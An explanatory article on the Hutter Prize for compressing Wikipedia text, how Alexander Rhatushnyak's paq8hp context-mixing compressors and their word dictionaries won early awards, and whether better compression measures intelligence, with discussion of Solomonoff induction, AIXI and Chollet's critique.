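# Rhatushnyak's paq8hp compressors and the Hutter Prize's claim that compression measures intelligence

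## The Hutter Prize and the link between compression and prediction

The Hutter Prize is a standing cash award for lossless compression, which makes a file smaller while allowing the original to be restored exactly. All entrants compress the same sample of the English Wikipedia, and anyone who beats the record by enough receives money in proportion to the improvement. Bowery (2006) announced the contest on a Usenet newsgroup on 6 August 2006, in *Introducing the Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge*. Marcus Hutter, an artificial intelligence researcher then at the Dalle Molle Institute in Switzerland, provided the purse of 50,000 euros. The Hutter Prize's *Pledge Agreement*, a form for further donors, states that Hutter chaired the committee, acted as arbiter and managed the fund, while Matt Mahoney ran the competition and Jim Bowery verified claims and looked for sponsors.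 Mahoney, who wrote compression software, already ran an unfunded ranking of compressors on the same Wikipedia text. Alexander Rhatushnyak won the first two awards, in 2006 and 2007, with a series of programs named paq8hp.

*500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the Hutter Prize's home page, says the contest is motivated by the idea that "being able to compress well is closely related to acting intelligently". The premise is that a program is more intelligent to the extent that it compresses human knowledge better. The step from compression to prediction is ordinary information theory, and nobody in the debate seriously disputes it. For the step from prediction to intelligent action, Hutter relies on AIXI, his own theory of an ideal agent.

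### From predictions to bytes

No lossless compressor can shorten every file. There are 2^n different files of n bits, and each needs a different output so that the decompressor can tell which one to restore, but there are too few shorter outputs for all of them. According to the FAQ for the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, fewer than 0.4% of all files can shrink by even a single byte. A compressor therefore has to predict which files are likely, reserve its short codes for them, and accept longer codes for the rest.

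A symbol to which the model gave probability p takes about log2(1/p) bits to encode, which is 0.15 bits at p = 0.9, 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 3.32 bits at p = 0.1. In an example from the *Neural Network Compression FAQ*, the text so far is "the cat in th", and the model gives the letter e a probability of 0.3 and b a probability of 0.003. Encoding e would take 1.74 bits, and encoding b would take 8.38, slightly more than the 8 bits that an uncompressed character occupies.

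Overconfidence also makes the compressed file longer. Suppose the next bit is a 1 nine times in ten. If a model gives a 1 a probability of 0.9, encoding the bit takes 0.47 bits on average. At 0.5 it takes a full bit, and at 0.99 it takes 0.68, because the rare 0s take so many bits to encode. Ted Dunning sketched the general proof in a reply to Bowery's announcement. If p is the true distribution and q the model's, the average code length is the sum of p log(1/q), which exceeds the lowest possible average by the sum of p log(p/q). Since log x is never more than x − 1, this excess is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. Dunning's point was that this was already known. Mahoney agreed, credited it to Claude Shannon's work of 1948, and said that Hutter had proved something else, about how an agent should act.

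A file cannot hold 0.15 of a bit, so a compressor must pool the fractions. Arithmetic coding does this by turning the whole message into one number between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a model always gives 1 a probability of 0.9, and the message is 1, 1, 0. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and assigns the lower nine tenths to 1 and the upper tenth to 0. The first bit is 1, so it keeps 0 to 0.9. It divides that interval in the same proportions, and the second 1 narrows it to 0 to 0.81. The final 0 selects the top tenth of that, from 0.729 to 0.81. Any number inside this last interval identifies the message, such as 0.75, which is 0.11 in binary. The decoder repeats these divisions. The number 0.75 is below 0.9, so the first bit was 1. It is also below 0.81, so the second was 1, and above 0.729, so the third was 0.

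The final interval is 0.081 wide, the product of the three probabilities. Identifying an interval of width w takes about log2(1/w) bits. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the bits for each symbol add up to 0.152 + 0.152 + 3.322, or about 3.63. Rounding to a whole number of bits matters a lot for three symbols but hardly at all for a long file. Mahoney (2006) notes in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that the code as a whole comes within one bit of the optimum.

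The decoder receives neither the text nor the probabilities, but it can reconstruct both because each prediction depends only on text already coded. Once the decoder has recovered the first thousand characters, it runs the same predictor on them, gets the same probabilities for the next character, uses them to decode that character, and repeats the process. The two sets of predictions must match exactly, since a single discrepancy could garble everything after it. The model can also train on the file while coding it. The decoder relearns the same weights from the text it has restored, so they don't have to be stored.

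Bits per character and perplexity are two common ways to express code length. Bits per character is the compressed size in bits divided by the number of characters (in practice, bytes) in the original. The record that entrants had to beat in August 2006 was 18,324,887 bytes for a file of 100 million, or 1.466 bits per character. Perplexity, the usual score for language models, is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. If each character is a token, 1.466 bits gives a perplexity of 2.76, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.76 equally likely characters. If each token were five characters long, the same compression would give 7.33 bits per token and a perplexity of about 161. Perplexities are therefore comparable only between models that divide the text into the same tokens. For a given text and set of tokens, a lower perplexity means a shorter code.

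### Kolmogorov complexity

Counting symbol frequencies does not reveal every regularity. The FAQ gives the example of a string of 1,000 digits that starts with 14159 and ends with 01989. A coder that finds no pattern gives each digit a probability of one tenth and uses 3.32 bits to encode it, or about 415 bytes for the whole string. Someone who recognises the digits as the decimals of π can replace them with a short program that computes π, and can also predict the 1,001st digit. The saving grows with the length of the string, because the coder would need about 415,000 bytes for a million digits, while the program would hardly change.

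A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the string, because a program in one language can include a compiler for another. The complexity of the Wikipedia file is the theoretical minimum size of a contest entry, and the size of each record entry is an upper bound on that complexity.

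Nobody can compute the floor, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, in general. Mahoney's proof is by contradiction. If a program could calculate the complexity of any string, a few extra lines would make it search all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least 10,000 bits. But that program would be shorter than 10,000 bits (if not, one picks a larger number), so the string it prints would have a description shorter than its complexity, which is impossible. An entrant who reached the shortest possible program would therefore have no general way of knowing it. Mahoney also gives an example of a pattern that exists but can't be found in practice, a billion zero bytes encrypted with a strong cipher and the key "foobar". The description fits on one line, but the data looks random without the key.

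### The test file

The prize's original file, enwik8, is the first 100 million bytes of a copy of the English Wikipedia dated 3 March 2006. Bowery had suggested Wikipedia as the text for an earlier contest proposal, the C-Prize. The organisers call Wikipedia a good snapshot of human knowledge. Mahoney adds the practical reason that many people have edited and corrected the text, so a compressor wastes little space on misspellings.

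The test file mixes English text with markup. Mahoney's *About the Test Data* shows a sample in which XML tags wrap each article and record its title, an identification number, the time of the last edit and the editor's name. The articles also contain codes for links, tables, images and citations. When Mahoney removed all this, about 75 million of the 100 million bytes remained. The tags follow rigid patterns and compress easily, while editors' identification numbers are close to random and compress badly. An entrant can save bytes by modelling the layout of a Wikipedia page, without modelling English any better. Mahoney argues that the layout follows simpler rules than the language, so most of the difficulty is still in the text.

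The sample size was a compromise. Mahoney wanted a gigabyte, roughly the amount of language an adult has taken in since birth. Hutter preferred 100 megabytes so that more people could take part with the home computers of 2006. An ordinary zip program reduces enwik8 to 36.4 million bytes, about twice the record size at the launch.

### The rules and the award

An entry's score is the combined size of the compressed file and the program that decompresses it. The award was 50,000 euros × (1 − S/L), where L was the old record and S the new total. The minimum improvement was 1%, which paid 500 euros. At first, this meant saving about 183,000 bytes, and roughly every 366 bytes beyond that earned another euro. The new total then became the record to beat, while the fund stayed at 50,000 euros. Each entry was open to public comment for 30 days before an award. Entrants could tune a program so closely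 to enwik8 that it would be useless on any other file. The Hutter Prize has kept the formula, with ten times the money, for enwik9, the one-gigabyte file that replaced enwik8 in 2020.

The limits on time and memory took longer to settle. Mahoney's benchmark at first asked only for "reasonable" resources, but two entries that arrived within hours of each other on 16 August 2006 showed that exact limits were needed. Rudi Cilibrasi's raq8g improved on the record by 0.9% with one gigabyte of memory, just short of the threshold, and by 2.0% when Mahoney tried it with two. Dmitry Shkarin's durilca gained 1.5% with two gigabytes and less than 1% with one. Neither entry won a prize, and both disappeared from the prize page. In *Hutter prize entries?*, Goldshteyn (2006) asked why they had disappeared. Mahoney replied that there was a dispute over what the rules were, and gave the new limits: one gigabyte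 of memory, ten gigabytes of temporary files and under eight hours on a "1 GHz machine".

The organisers later relaxed the time limit. The University of Helsinki's course page for *3 Concepts* quotes the rule as less than 10 hours on a 2 GHz Pentium 4, with the same memory and disk space. This fits the contest's table, in which the winning entry of May 2007 ran for nine hours on such a processor.

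### Why the program's size counts

The Hutter Prize counts the size of the decompressor as well as the compressed file. Otherwise, an entrant could win with an archive of zero bytes and a 100-megabyte decompressor that simply printed enwik8. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* points out that a system that memorises the answers has only moved them from the compressed file into the model, so they still count towards the total size. The FAQ expresses this total as log2(1/P) + C, where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole file and C is the length of the model. A model that contains the file reduces the first term to zero but makes C as large as the file. A model that gives all files equal probability is tiny but doesn't compress the file. The best entry lies between these extremes. The organisers' main complaint about perplexity, as researchers usually report it, is that it leaves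 out C.

Steve Richfield objected on the newsgroup that the rule would divert effort into writing concise code. The worry looks exaggerated for the programs of 2006. The program behind the opening record took up 35,328 bytes, or 0.19% of the total, so even eliminating it would have fallen well short of the 1% threshold.

The rule did decide which program set that record. The candidates both came from PAQ8, a family of open-source compressors that Mahoney began, which combine the forecasts of many small models to predict each bit. Mahoney's own paq8f had no dictionary. Rhatushnyak's paq8h came with a large English one, and before compression it replaced common words with short codes. Mahoney, in *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, gives the sizes in bytes:

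| Program | Compressed enwik8 | Program and dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| paq8f | 18,289,559 | 34,371 | 18,323,930 |
| paq8h | 17,674,700 | 801,612 | 18,476,312 |

The dictionary version produced a file 614,859 bytes (3.4%) smaller, but its total was still about 152,000 bytes larger once the program was added. The benchmark counts the zipped size of programs, whereas the prize counted paq8f's executable unzipped, at 35,328 bytes, which gives the official baseline of 18,324,887 bytes.

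A dictionary adds a fixed number of bytes, while the number it saves grows with the amount of text. At the rate in the table, paq8h would have needed about 125 million bytes of text to offset its extra 767,000 bytes, a little more than enwik8 contains. Mahoney did rank paq8h first on the gigabyte file when the prize began. To win on the smaller file, Rhatushnyak had to remove most of the dictionary's bytes while keeping its benefit.

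## How the paq8hp programs worked and where their gains came from

Since 2004, Rhatushnyak had been working under a rule that counted the program's size. The Calgary Challenge, an older contest, required entrants to fit a decompressor and 14 standard test files into as few bytes as possible. Mahoney won in January 2004 with an entry of 645,667 bytes (Mahoney, *The PAQ Data Compression Programs*). Rhatushnyak submitted an entry of 637,116 bytes that April and had reached 609,650 by July with a program called PAQAR. According to *Data Compression Explained* (Mahoney, 2010), PAQAR differed from Mahoney's PAQ6 mainly in having many more stages to combine and correct predictions. In March 2006 Rhatushnyak released paq8h, the direct ancestor of the paq8hp series.

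Bowery (2007), in *Alexander Ratushnyak Wins Second Hutter Prize Payout*, reports that Rhatushnyak had studied data compression since 1991, held a doctorate and worked as a software engineer. Most of the time spent on versions 6 to 12 went into planning, running and interpreting experiments.

### One bit through the model

For each bit of the file, PAQ8 combines the predictions of many small models, a method called context mixing.

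Each model bases its forecast on part of the earlier data, called its context. If the text so far is "the cat in th", one model might use the last two letters, "th", and another the last four. A word model might use the unfinished word and the word before it, treating capitals as lower case. A context can also skip bytes. The match model instead finds the last place where a long stretch of the recent text occurred before, and forecasts whatever followed it.

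For each context, the program keeps a bit history, a byte that records roughly how many 0s and 1s have followed that context and which came last. Recent bits get more weight. In ZPAQ, a later compressor by Mahoney with a similar design, ten 0s followed by a 1 are recorded as seven 0s and one 1, because the unexpected bit reduces the larger count.

A second table turns each history into a probability. The program keeps adjusting this table, so its forecast after "ten 0s and then a 1" depends on what has followed such histories elsewhere in the file. On the Calgary files, Mahoney compared this two-step method with a table that maps contexts directly to probabilities. With four-byte contexts, the two-step method compressed the files to 1,010,329 bytes, 5.6% smaller than the direct table's 1,069,981. With no earlier bytes as context, its output was about 2% larger than the direct table's.

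The program now has many forecasts and needs one. Probability theory alone does not determine how to combine them. Two contexts may each have occurred often enough to give reliable forecasts without ever having occurred together, and then any combined probability is possible. PAQ8 uses a weighted sum, after a change of scale:

p = squash(Σ wᵢ · stretch(pᵢ))

Here pᵢ is the probability that model i assigns to the next bit being 1, and wᵢ is that model's weight. The function stretch(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), and squash(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) reverses it. Stretching turns 0.5 into 0, so a model that predicts 0.5 contributes nothing, while a prediction of 0.99 becomes 4.6 and has a large effect.

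Suppose two models give the next bit a 0.8 and a 0.6 probability of being a 1, and their weights are 0.7 and 0.5. The stretched forecasts are 1.386 and 0.405. The weighted sum is 0.970 + 0.203 = 1.173, and squashing it gives about 0.76. Encoding the next bit then takes 0.39 bits if it is a 1 and 2.08 bits if it is a 0. The weights need not add up to 1. With both weights at 1, the same forecasts would combine to 0.86, higher than either, which is reasonable if the models rely on separate evidence.

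Once the bit y is known, the program changes each weight:

wᵢ := wᵢ + λ · (y − p) · stretch(pᵢ)

The learning rate λ is typically about 0.01. If the bit in the example was a 1, the error y − p is 0.236, and the weights rise to 0.7033 and 0.5010. If it was a 0, the error is −0.764, and they fall to 0.6894 and 0.4969. The model whose prediction is further from 1/2 gains more weight when it is right and loses more when it is wrong. Each update changes the weights slightly in the direction that shortens the compressed file. When the bit is a 1, its code length is proportional to ln(1/p), whose slope with respect to wᵢ is −(1 − p) · stretch(pᵢ). For a 0, the slope is p · stretch(pᵢ). This is a small neural network that trains while it compresses. The program can also keep several sets of weights and choose between them by a short context, such as the bits already known of the current byte.

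A final table corrects systematic errors in the mixed forecast. The program rounds the forecast to one of about 32 levels and looks up that level together with a short context, such as the previous byte. Suppose the mixer often gives a 76% chance of a 1 after a certain letter, but a 1 follows 85% of the time. Each time this happens, the program moves the table entry about 1% of the way towards the actual bit, so the corrected forecast drifts towards 85%.

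The arithmetic coder then uses the corrected probability to encode the bit, and the program updates its histories, tables and weights before moving to the next bit. The decompressor repeats all of this work, so it is just as slow. On Mahoney's test machine, paq8hp12 took about 3.6 hours to compress enwik8 and the same time to restore it.

### The dictionary

The paq8hp programs replaced common words with short codes, a technique Przemyslaw Skibinski had added to a PAQ program in January 2005. Rhatushnyak submitted his first prize entry, paq8hkcc, on 20 August 2006, two weeks after the prize launched. Its program was 244,224 bytes, compared with about 800,000 for paq8h zipped with its dictionary, and the entry's total size was 2.6% below the baseline. The next day's entry, paq8hp1, used a dictionary tuned to enwik8. The build process put the dictionary inside the executable, which wrote the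 dictionary to a temporary file when it ran.

The first four paq8hp dictionaries contained the same 43,600 words. In paq8hp3, 80 words had one-byte codes, 2,560 had two-byte codes and 40,960 had three-byte codes. A capital letter became a special marker followed by the lower-case letter, so that "The" and "the" could share an entry.

Without the dictionary, the predictor would still learn common words, but only after they appeared in the file. The dictionary supplies their spelling from the start. It also lets a short context cover more text, since four bytes might hold two or three coded words instead of part of one.

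Over the next versions Rhatushnyak changed the order of the words, and so which word had which code:

- In paq8hp2, the 80 most frequent words stood in groups by syntactic type, such as pronouns and prepositions.
- In paq8hp3, the words with one-byte and two-byte codes formed groups by meaning or by common suffix. The program sorted the remaining words from their last letter backwards, which puts "walking" near "talking".
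- In paq8hp4, many words with three-byte codes also moved into groups by meaning.
- In paq8hp5, the dictionary grew by 1,280 words to 44,880.

The order matters because the program predicts a code one bit at a time. Suppose the days of the week have neighbouring codes that begin with the same bits. After "on", the model can give those opening bits a high probability and leave the choice of day to the last few. It can also use those opening bits alone as a context, so what followed "Monday" helps it predict what follows "Friday", even if "Friday" has been rare so far.

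Mahoney tested the dictionaries separately from Rhatushnyak's model by passing the converted text to ppmonstr, an unrelated compressor. Without a dictionary, ppmonstr reduced enwik8 to 19,062,555 bytes at best. With paq8hp1's dictionary, the total was 18,403,267 bytes including the compressed dictionary, a saving of 3.5%. Replacing that dictionary with paq8hp4's, which had the same words in a different order, made the compressed text another 151,133 bytes smaller. Because paq8hp4's grouped list was harder to compress than an alphabetical one, the dictionary took 26,400 bytes more, which left a net gain of 124,733 bytes, or 0.7%.

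Paq8hp's own archive shrank by 527,596 bytes between the same two versions. Some of the difference must come from changes to the model, and some may come from contexts that made better use of the groups than ppmonstr could. The ppmonstr test cannot separate these two effects.

### The awards and the published code

Rhatushnyak submitted paq8hp1 to paq8hp5 within five weeks. Each replaced the one before, and the committee paid only for the last. The Hutter Prize gives these sizes, in bytes, for the first three winners:

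| Program | Submitted | Archive | Program size | Total | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paq8hp5 | 25 September 2006 | 16,898,402 | 174,616 | 17,073,018 | 3,416 euros |
| paq8hp12 | 14 May 2007 | 16,381,959 | 99,696 | 16,481,655 | 1,732 euros |
| decomp8 | 23 May 2009 | 15,932,968 | 16,720 | 15,949,688 | 1,614 euros |

By then, the 1% threshold was hard to meet. Paq8hp6, submitted in November 2006, cleared it by only 88 bytes. Rhatushnyak replaced it with paq8hp7 in December and kept improving the program until the following May.

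The paq8hp programs are free software under the GNU General Public License, and their source code usually appeared some weeks after each entry. Mahoney posted the code of paq8hp5 on 27 October 2006. For the last three versions, the published code is for variants whose names end in "any", which accept every memory setting and keep the dictionary in separate files. Paq8hp12any produces the same archive as paq8hp12 at the contest's setting, in about 2.2 hours instead of 3.6. But its zipped size is 330,700 bytes, compared with 98,745 for the prize version, so it would have made a worse entry.

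Much less is known about decomp8. An older copy of Mahoney's benchmark describes it as a Windows decompressor and an archive, with no compressor. When it runs, it creates a temporary dictionary similar to paq8hp12's. Rhatushnyak submitted the first version in March 2009 and made two updates, which together removed 36,989 bytes. Outsiders could check that it restored enwik8, but unlike with paq8hp, they couldn't run its method on another text.

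### Sources of the gains

Paq8hp5's program was 139,288 bytes larger than paq8f's, which set the baseline, but its archive was 1,391,157 bytes smaller. Rhatushnyak therefore saved about ten bytes of archive for every byte he added to the program. From paq8hp5 to paq8hp12, the program and the archive both shrank, saving 591,363 bytes in total, of which 74,920 (13%) came from the program. More than half of that reduction in program size came with paq8hp9, which ran at only one memory setting.

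The same division is less informative for decomp8. Its program was 82,976 bytes smaller than paq8hp12's and its archive 448,991 bytes smaller. But a 16,720-byte program is too small to hold a dictionary of this kind, since even the alphabetical list took 81,190 bytes when ppmonstr compressed it. The dictionary had probably moved into the archive, in which case the 448,991-byte reduction understates how much better decomp8 compressed the text itself.

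Separating the model's contribution from the dictionary's is harder. Two other programs each added roughly one of the two to paq8f. Skibinski's paq8g added a large English dictionary, and its archive was 2.6% smaller than paq8f's. Bill Pettis's paq8j took model improvements from paq8hp5 but no dictionary, and its archive was only 0.4% smaller. Paq8hp5 had both a dictionary and a new model, and its archive was 7.6% smaller than paq8f's, far more than the two savings combined.

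The 0.4% gain probably understates the value of the model improvements, because Rhatushnyak developed them for text in which codes had already replaced most words. In paq8hp5, a context made from the opening bits of a code identifies a group of related words, but in ordinary text those bits have no such meaning. Pettis was also building a general-purpose compressor and may not have taken every change. Paq8g's dictionary was not tuned to enwik8 or grouped the way Rhatushnyak's was. Much of the 7.6% probably depended on the dictionary and the model working together.

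Paq8hp8 used the same dictionary as paq8hp7, so the dictionary doesn't account for its archive being 51,147 bytes (0.3%) smaller. The program grew by only 136 bytes.

### Tuning to the test file

Rhatushnyak chose the dictionary for enwik8 and experimented repeatedly on the same file, so some of the gains might have been useless on other files. The larger file, enwik9, provides a partial test. In Mahoney's results at the same memory setting, paq8hp6's archive was 5.3% smaller than paq8h's on enwik8 and 5.7% smaller on enwik9. Enwik9 begins with enwik8, but the gain also holds for the other 900 million bytes. Subtracting the enwik8 archives from the enwik9 archives leaves about 129.5 million bytes for paq8h and 122.1 million for paq8hp6, a 5.7% reduction.

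The pattern continued in later versions such as paq8hp9, whose archive was 6.6% smaller than paq8h's on enwik8 and 7.1% smaller on enwik9. The improvement therefore did not come from memorising quirks of the first 100 million bytes. Mahoney notes that paq8hp5 would have done better on enwik9 with a larger dictionary, because Rhatushnyak had chosen the dictionary's size for enwik8.

However, both files come from the same Wikipedia dump and share the same markup and kind of prose, so the comparison cannot show how well the gains carry over to novels or letters. The software page *Data Compression Programs* says that paq8hp12any compresses English text better and faster than paq8l, a general-purpose PAQ8 program of 2007, but does worse on images and other binary data. Its specialisation therefore extended at least to English text in general, at the expense of other kinds of file.

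### Levels of structure

In *What Hutter Prize winning entries reveal about descriptive complexity*, Rhatushnyak later gave a general account of where such gains come from. If a program predicts one bit at a time and has no built-in knowledge of its input, giving it more memory and time makes the compressed file smaller, but each doubling helps less than the last. The file's size approaches a floor C, as in the curve y = C + 1/x, where x is the amount of computing.

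Knowledge of the data's structure lowers C. In enwik8, bits form symbols, symbols form words, words form sentences, and sentences form paragraphs and then articles. A program that uses symbols has a lower floor than one that uses only bits, and a dictionary of words lowers the floor again. Knowledge of parts of speech and punctuation rules lowers it further at the sentence level. A program could also switch models on and off for different types of paragraph, or group similar articles, such as those about people or places. Rhatushnyak suggests that the floors may be close to the text's Kolmogorov complexity for programming languages with different amounts of built-in knowledge. The size of the decompressor must then count, and so in some way must the complexity hidden in the processor, the operating system and the standard libraries.

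The essay describes these curves without measuring them, but the benchmark supports the step from symbols to words. Doubling paq8f's memory, from 854 to 1,693 megabytes, made its archive 1.2% smaller. Adding a dictionary at the lower memory setting, as in paq8g, made the archive 2.6% smaller, not counting the dictionary itself, and cut the running time by more than a third. The word groups in paq8hp, which put pronouns or prepositions together, also give the model some information about sentences.

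Rhatushnyak thinks a simple but very slow predictor, such as a neural network with many layers, could eventually discover all these rules from the data, without a programmer supplying them. It would probably need about as many layers as the data has levels of structure, and more cells in each layer than there are rules to learn. He argues that, for now, supplying the most important rules by hand reaches the same compressed size with much less computing, but he expects progress in neural networks to change that.

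## The argument from better compression to more intelligence

The Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* argues in four steps: better compression is better prediction, the shortest description of the data gives the best predictions, prediction combined with planning gives intelligence, and a smaller Wikipedia file therefore shows a more intelligent program. The mathematical support is strong for the first step and much weaker by the last.

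### Better compression is better prediction

The proof that the true probabilities give the shortest code is about an average over the whole file, in which every bit counts equally. It doesn't show that the better compressor guesses right more often.

Suppose two programs predict a series of yes-or-no answers. Program A always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, so its best guess is always right, and it uses 0.74 bits per answer. Program B gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 nine times in ten and 0.4 otherwise. It averages 0.15 bits per answer, a fifth of A's figure, but its best guess is wrong one time in ten.

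The reply is that a program which is always right should be more confident. A correction table like the one in PAQ8 would raise A's 0.6 towards 1, giving A the shorter code. Code length measures how good the probabilities are, and an agent needs good probabilities to weigh risks. But the average code length doesn't show where the savings come from, which becomes a problem in the last step of the argument.

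### The shortest description predicts best

A rule that fits all the data so far can still predict the next item wrongly. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2k continues it with 10, but 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Occam's razor is the preference for the simpler rule.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a method of prediction. Solomonoff induction keeps every program whose output agrees with the data so far and gives each a weight of 2^(−length), where length is in bits. This weight is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. Suppose only two programs remain, a 10-bit program that predicts the next bit is 1 and a 13-bit program that predicts it is 0. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the probability of a 1 is 8/9.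 If a 0 appears, the method discards the shorter program.

The method has a bound on its errors. Suppose an endless sequence of bits has Kolmogorov complexity K, meaning that its shortest program is K bits long. That program alone contributes a weight of 2^(−K) to the combined forecast, so the forecast never gives the true sequence a lower probability than that. Each wrong prediction means that the actual bit had a probability of at most one half, which at least halves the running probability of the sequence. This can happen at most K times, so a sequence with a 1,000-bit program causes at most 1,000 errors, however long it runs. If the source is partly random, the same reasoning limits the total extra code length, compared with using the true probabilities, to about the complexity of the source.

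Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so practical compressors can only approximate it, and the bound does not automatically carry over to them. The bound is also useless if the source is more complex than the available data. The argument therefore also assumes that the world is simple enough, and according to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), philosophers still have no agreed, non-circular justification for Occam's razor. Unlucky data can also mislead the method. In an example from *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, a fair coin happens to give only zeros, and the shortest description then favours a coin that can only give zeros.

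The length of a program also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. This does limited harm to prediction, because changing the machine changes the bound on errors only by a constant (Leike and Hutter 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*). The constant can be large. If a machine is designed to have no programs of m bits or fewer, the bound guarantees nothing about the first m predictions. But all the prize entries run on the same kind of processor, so the choice of machine hardly affects the comparison between them.

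Legg (2006) proves in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a computable predictor cannot be both simple and very general. For any such predictor, a program can run it and always output the opposite of its prediction. The predictor is then wrong every time, yet the program is only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more, so no short program can learn to compress everything.

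Legg's result is a weaker objection for text than it seems, because the sequences that need complex predictors are extremely slow to compute. Given unlimited computing time, a single simple predictor eventually learns any sequence whose nth bit some program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps. Text written by people probably falls within that limit. But entrants had only hours of computing time, and Legg's argument also applies to measures of complexity that count running time.

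In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), Michael Timothy Bennett rejects the preference for short hypotheses, arguing that a rule's length depends on how someone writes it down, while how well it generalises depends on what it does. Bennett would choose the weakest rule that fits the examples, meaning the one that leaves the most possibilities open. If 2, 4 and 8 satisfy the rule and 9 does not, "even" is the shorter rule but "even or prime" is the weaker one. In Bennett's experiments on binary arithmetic, choosing weak rules over short ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500%.

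Bennett's proof that weakness is the best criterion assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which is a poor description of predicting English. Bennett also explains why short rules often work anyway. When the vocabulary is limited, a process that favours versatility, such as natural selection, tends to give short forms to the rules that generalise best. If human language developed in a similar way, short descriptions of text would still predict well, even if Bennett is right that weakness is the best criterion in general.

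### Prediction plus planning gives intelligence

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, adds planning to Solomonoff induction for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. At each turn the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI keeps every program that would have produced all the observations and rewards so far in response to its actions, and weights each by 2^(−length). For every available action, it calculates the expected total future reward across these programs, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later turn. It takes the action with the highest total.

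Suppose two programs remain, with weights of 8/9 and 1/9. The likelier program gives a reward of 0.1 for going left and nothing for going right. The other gives a reward of 1 for going right and nothing for going left. The expected reward is 0.089 for left and 0.111 for right, so AIXI goes right. Mahoney describes Hutter's result as a proof that the best behaviour is to guess that the shortest consistent program controls the environment. This simplifies the result, since an agent that considered only the shortest program would go left.

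By Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent is more intelligent the better it reaches its goals across many different environments. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which cannot exceed 1. The sum covers all computable environments, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. AIXI has the highest possible score because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from its equations. The score is uncomputable, which makes a practical test hard to build, as Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simple ones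 more weight.

A text compressor has no goals and takes no actions, so it scores badly on this definition. Legg and Hutter give IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low score because it excels in one environment and fails in almost all others. paq8hp12 would also score very low, even if one treated each prediction as an action and rewarded accuracy. The organisers answer that compression supplies the predictive part of intelligence and decision theory supplies the rest. On that account, the prize measures one component of intelligence, and how much better prediction helps an agent depends on its goal. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with complicated observations in which every action earns the maximum reward, so better prediction gains the agent nothing.

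The choice of reference machine matters much more here than it did for prediction. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that makes AIXI assign a high probability to getting zero reward forever if it leaves a certain routine. As long as AIXI expects a little reward from the routine, it never leaves, so it never learns that this belief is false. In one example, AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, but the routine gets only about a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. A pure predictor avoids this trap because it sees the next bit whatever it guessed.

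The intelligence score has the same weakness. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, gets almost the maximum score under some reference machine. These machines are contrived, and Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But Leike and Hutter report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which is a notable concession because Hutter funds the prize.

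More exploration would help AIXI discover that its initial beliefs are wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a possible environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as if it were the real one. Leike and Hutter warn that exploring enough to overcome any initial bias can require actions the agent expects to be very damaging or dangerous.

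*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) instead defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. For each task, the score is roughly the skill reached times the difficulty of generalising from the training examples, divided by the system's prior knowledge plus its experience. High skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Rhatushnyak's grouping of words by meaning is built-in knowledge of this kind.

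The prize does penalise both to some extent. Built-in knowledge makes the program larger. A program that learns while it compresses uses extra bits until it finds a pattern, so slower learning makes the archive larger. But the prize does not penalise the developer's experience. Rhatushnyak could try every change on enwik8, whereas Chollet wants tests with tasks the developer does not know in advance.

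Chollet also denies that generalising means compressing what worked in the past. Suppose a program is given two points on a line, −0.75 with the label False and 0.15 with the label True. One of the shortest rules that fit them is "True if x > 0". If a new point at −0.1 turns out to be True, this rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. The example shows that the shortest rule can fail, but the longer program would have failed instead if the new point had been False. Solomonoff induction would also keep the longer program in its mixture, with a lower weight, and PAQ8 itself stores a lot of past data for later use.

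Chollet's definition also has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks risk measuring aptitude for one type of abstract puzzle.

### A smaller Wikipedia file shows a smarter program

To connect file size with understanding, the organisers remove 12 words from a Wikipedia passage about HTML and XML, two markup languages. A simple pattern matcher can guess that the two words missing before the final "documents" are "HTML" and "XML", because they preceded the same word earlier. Someone who knows English can also work out "represented" from the grammar, and "two" by counting the types of reference listed in the sentence. An expert on markup can supply "attribute values" and probably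 "SGML", a related language. The organisers conclude that a program that restores text as well as a person should count as understanding it equally well.

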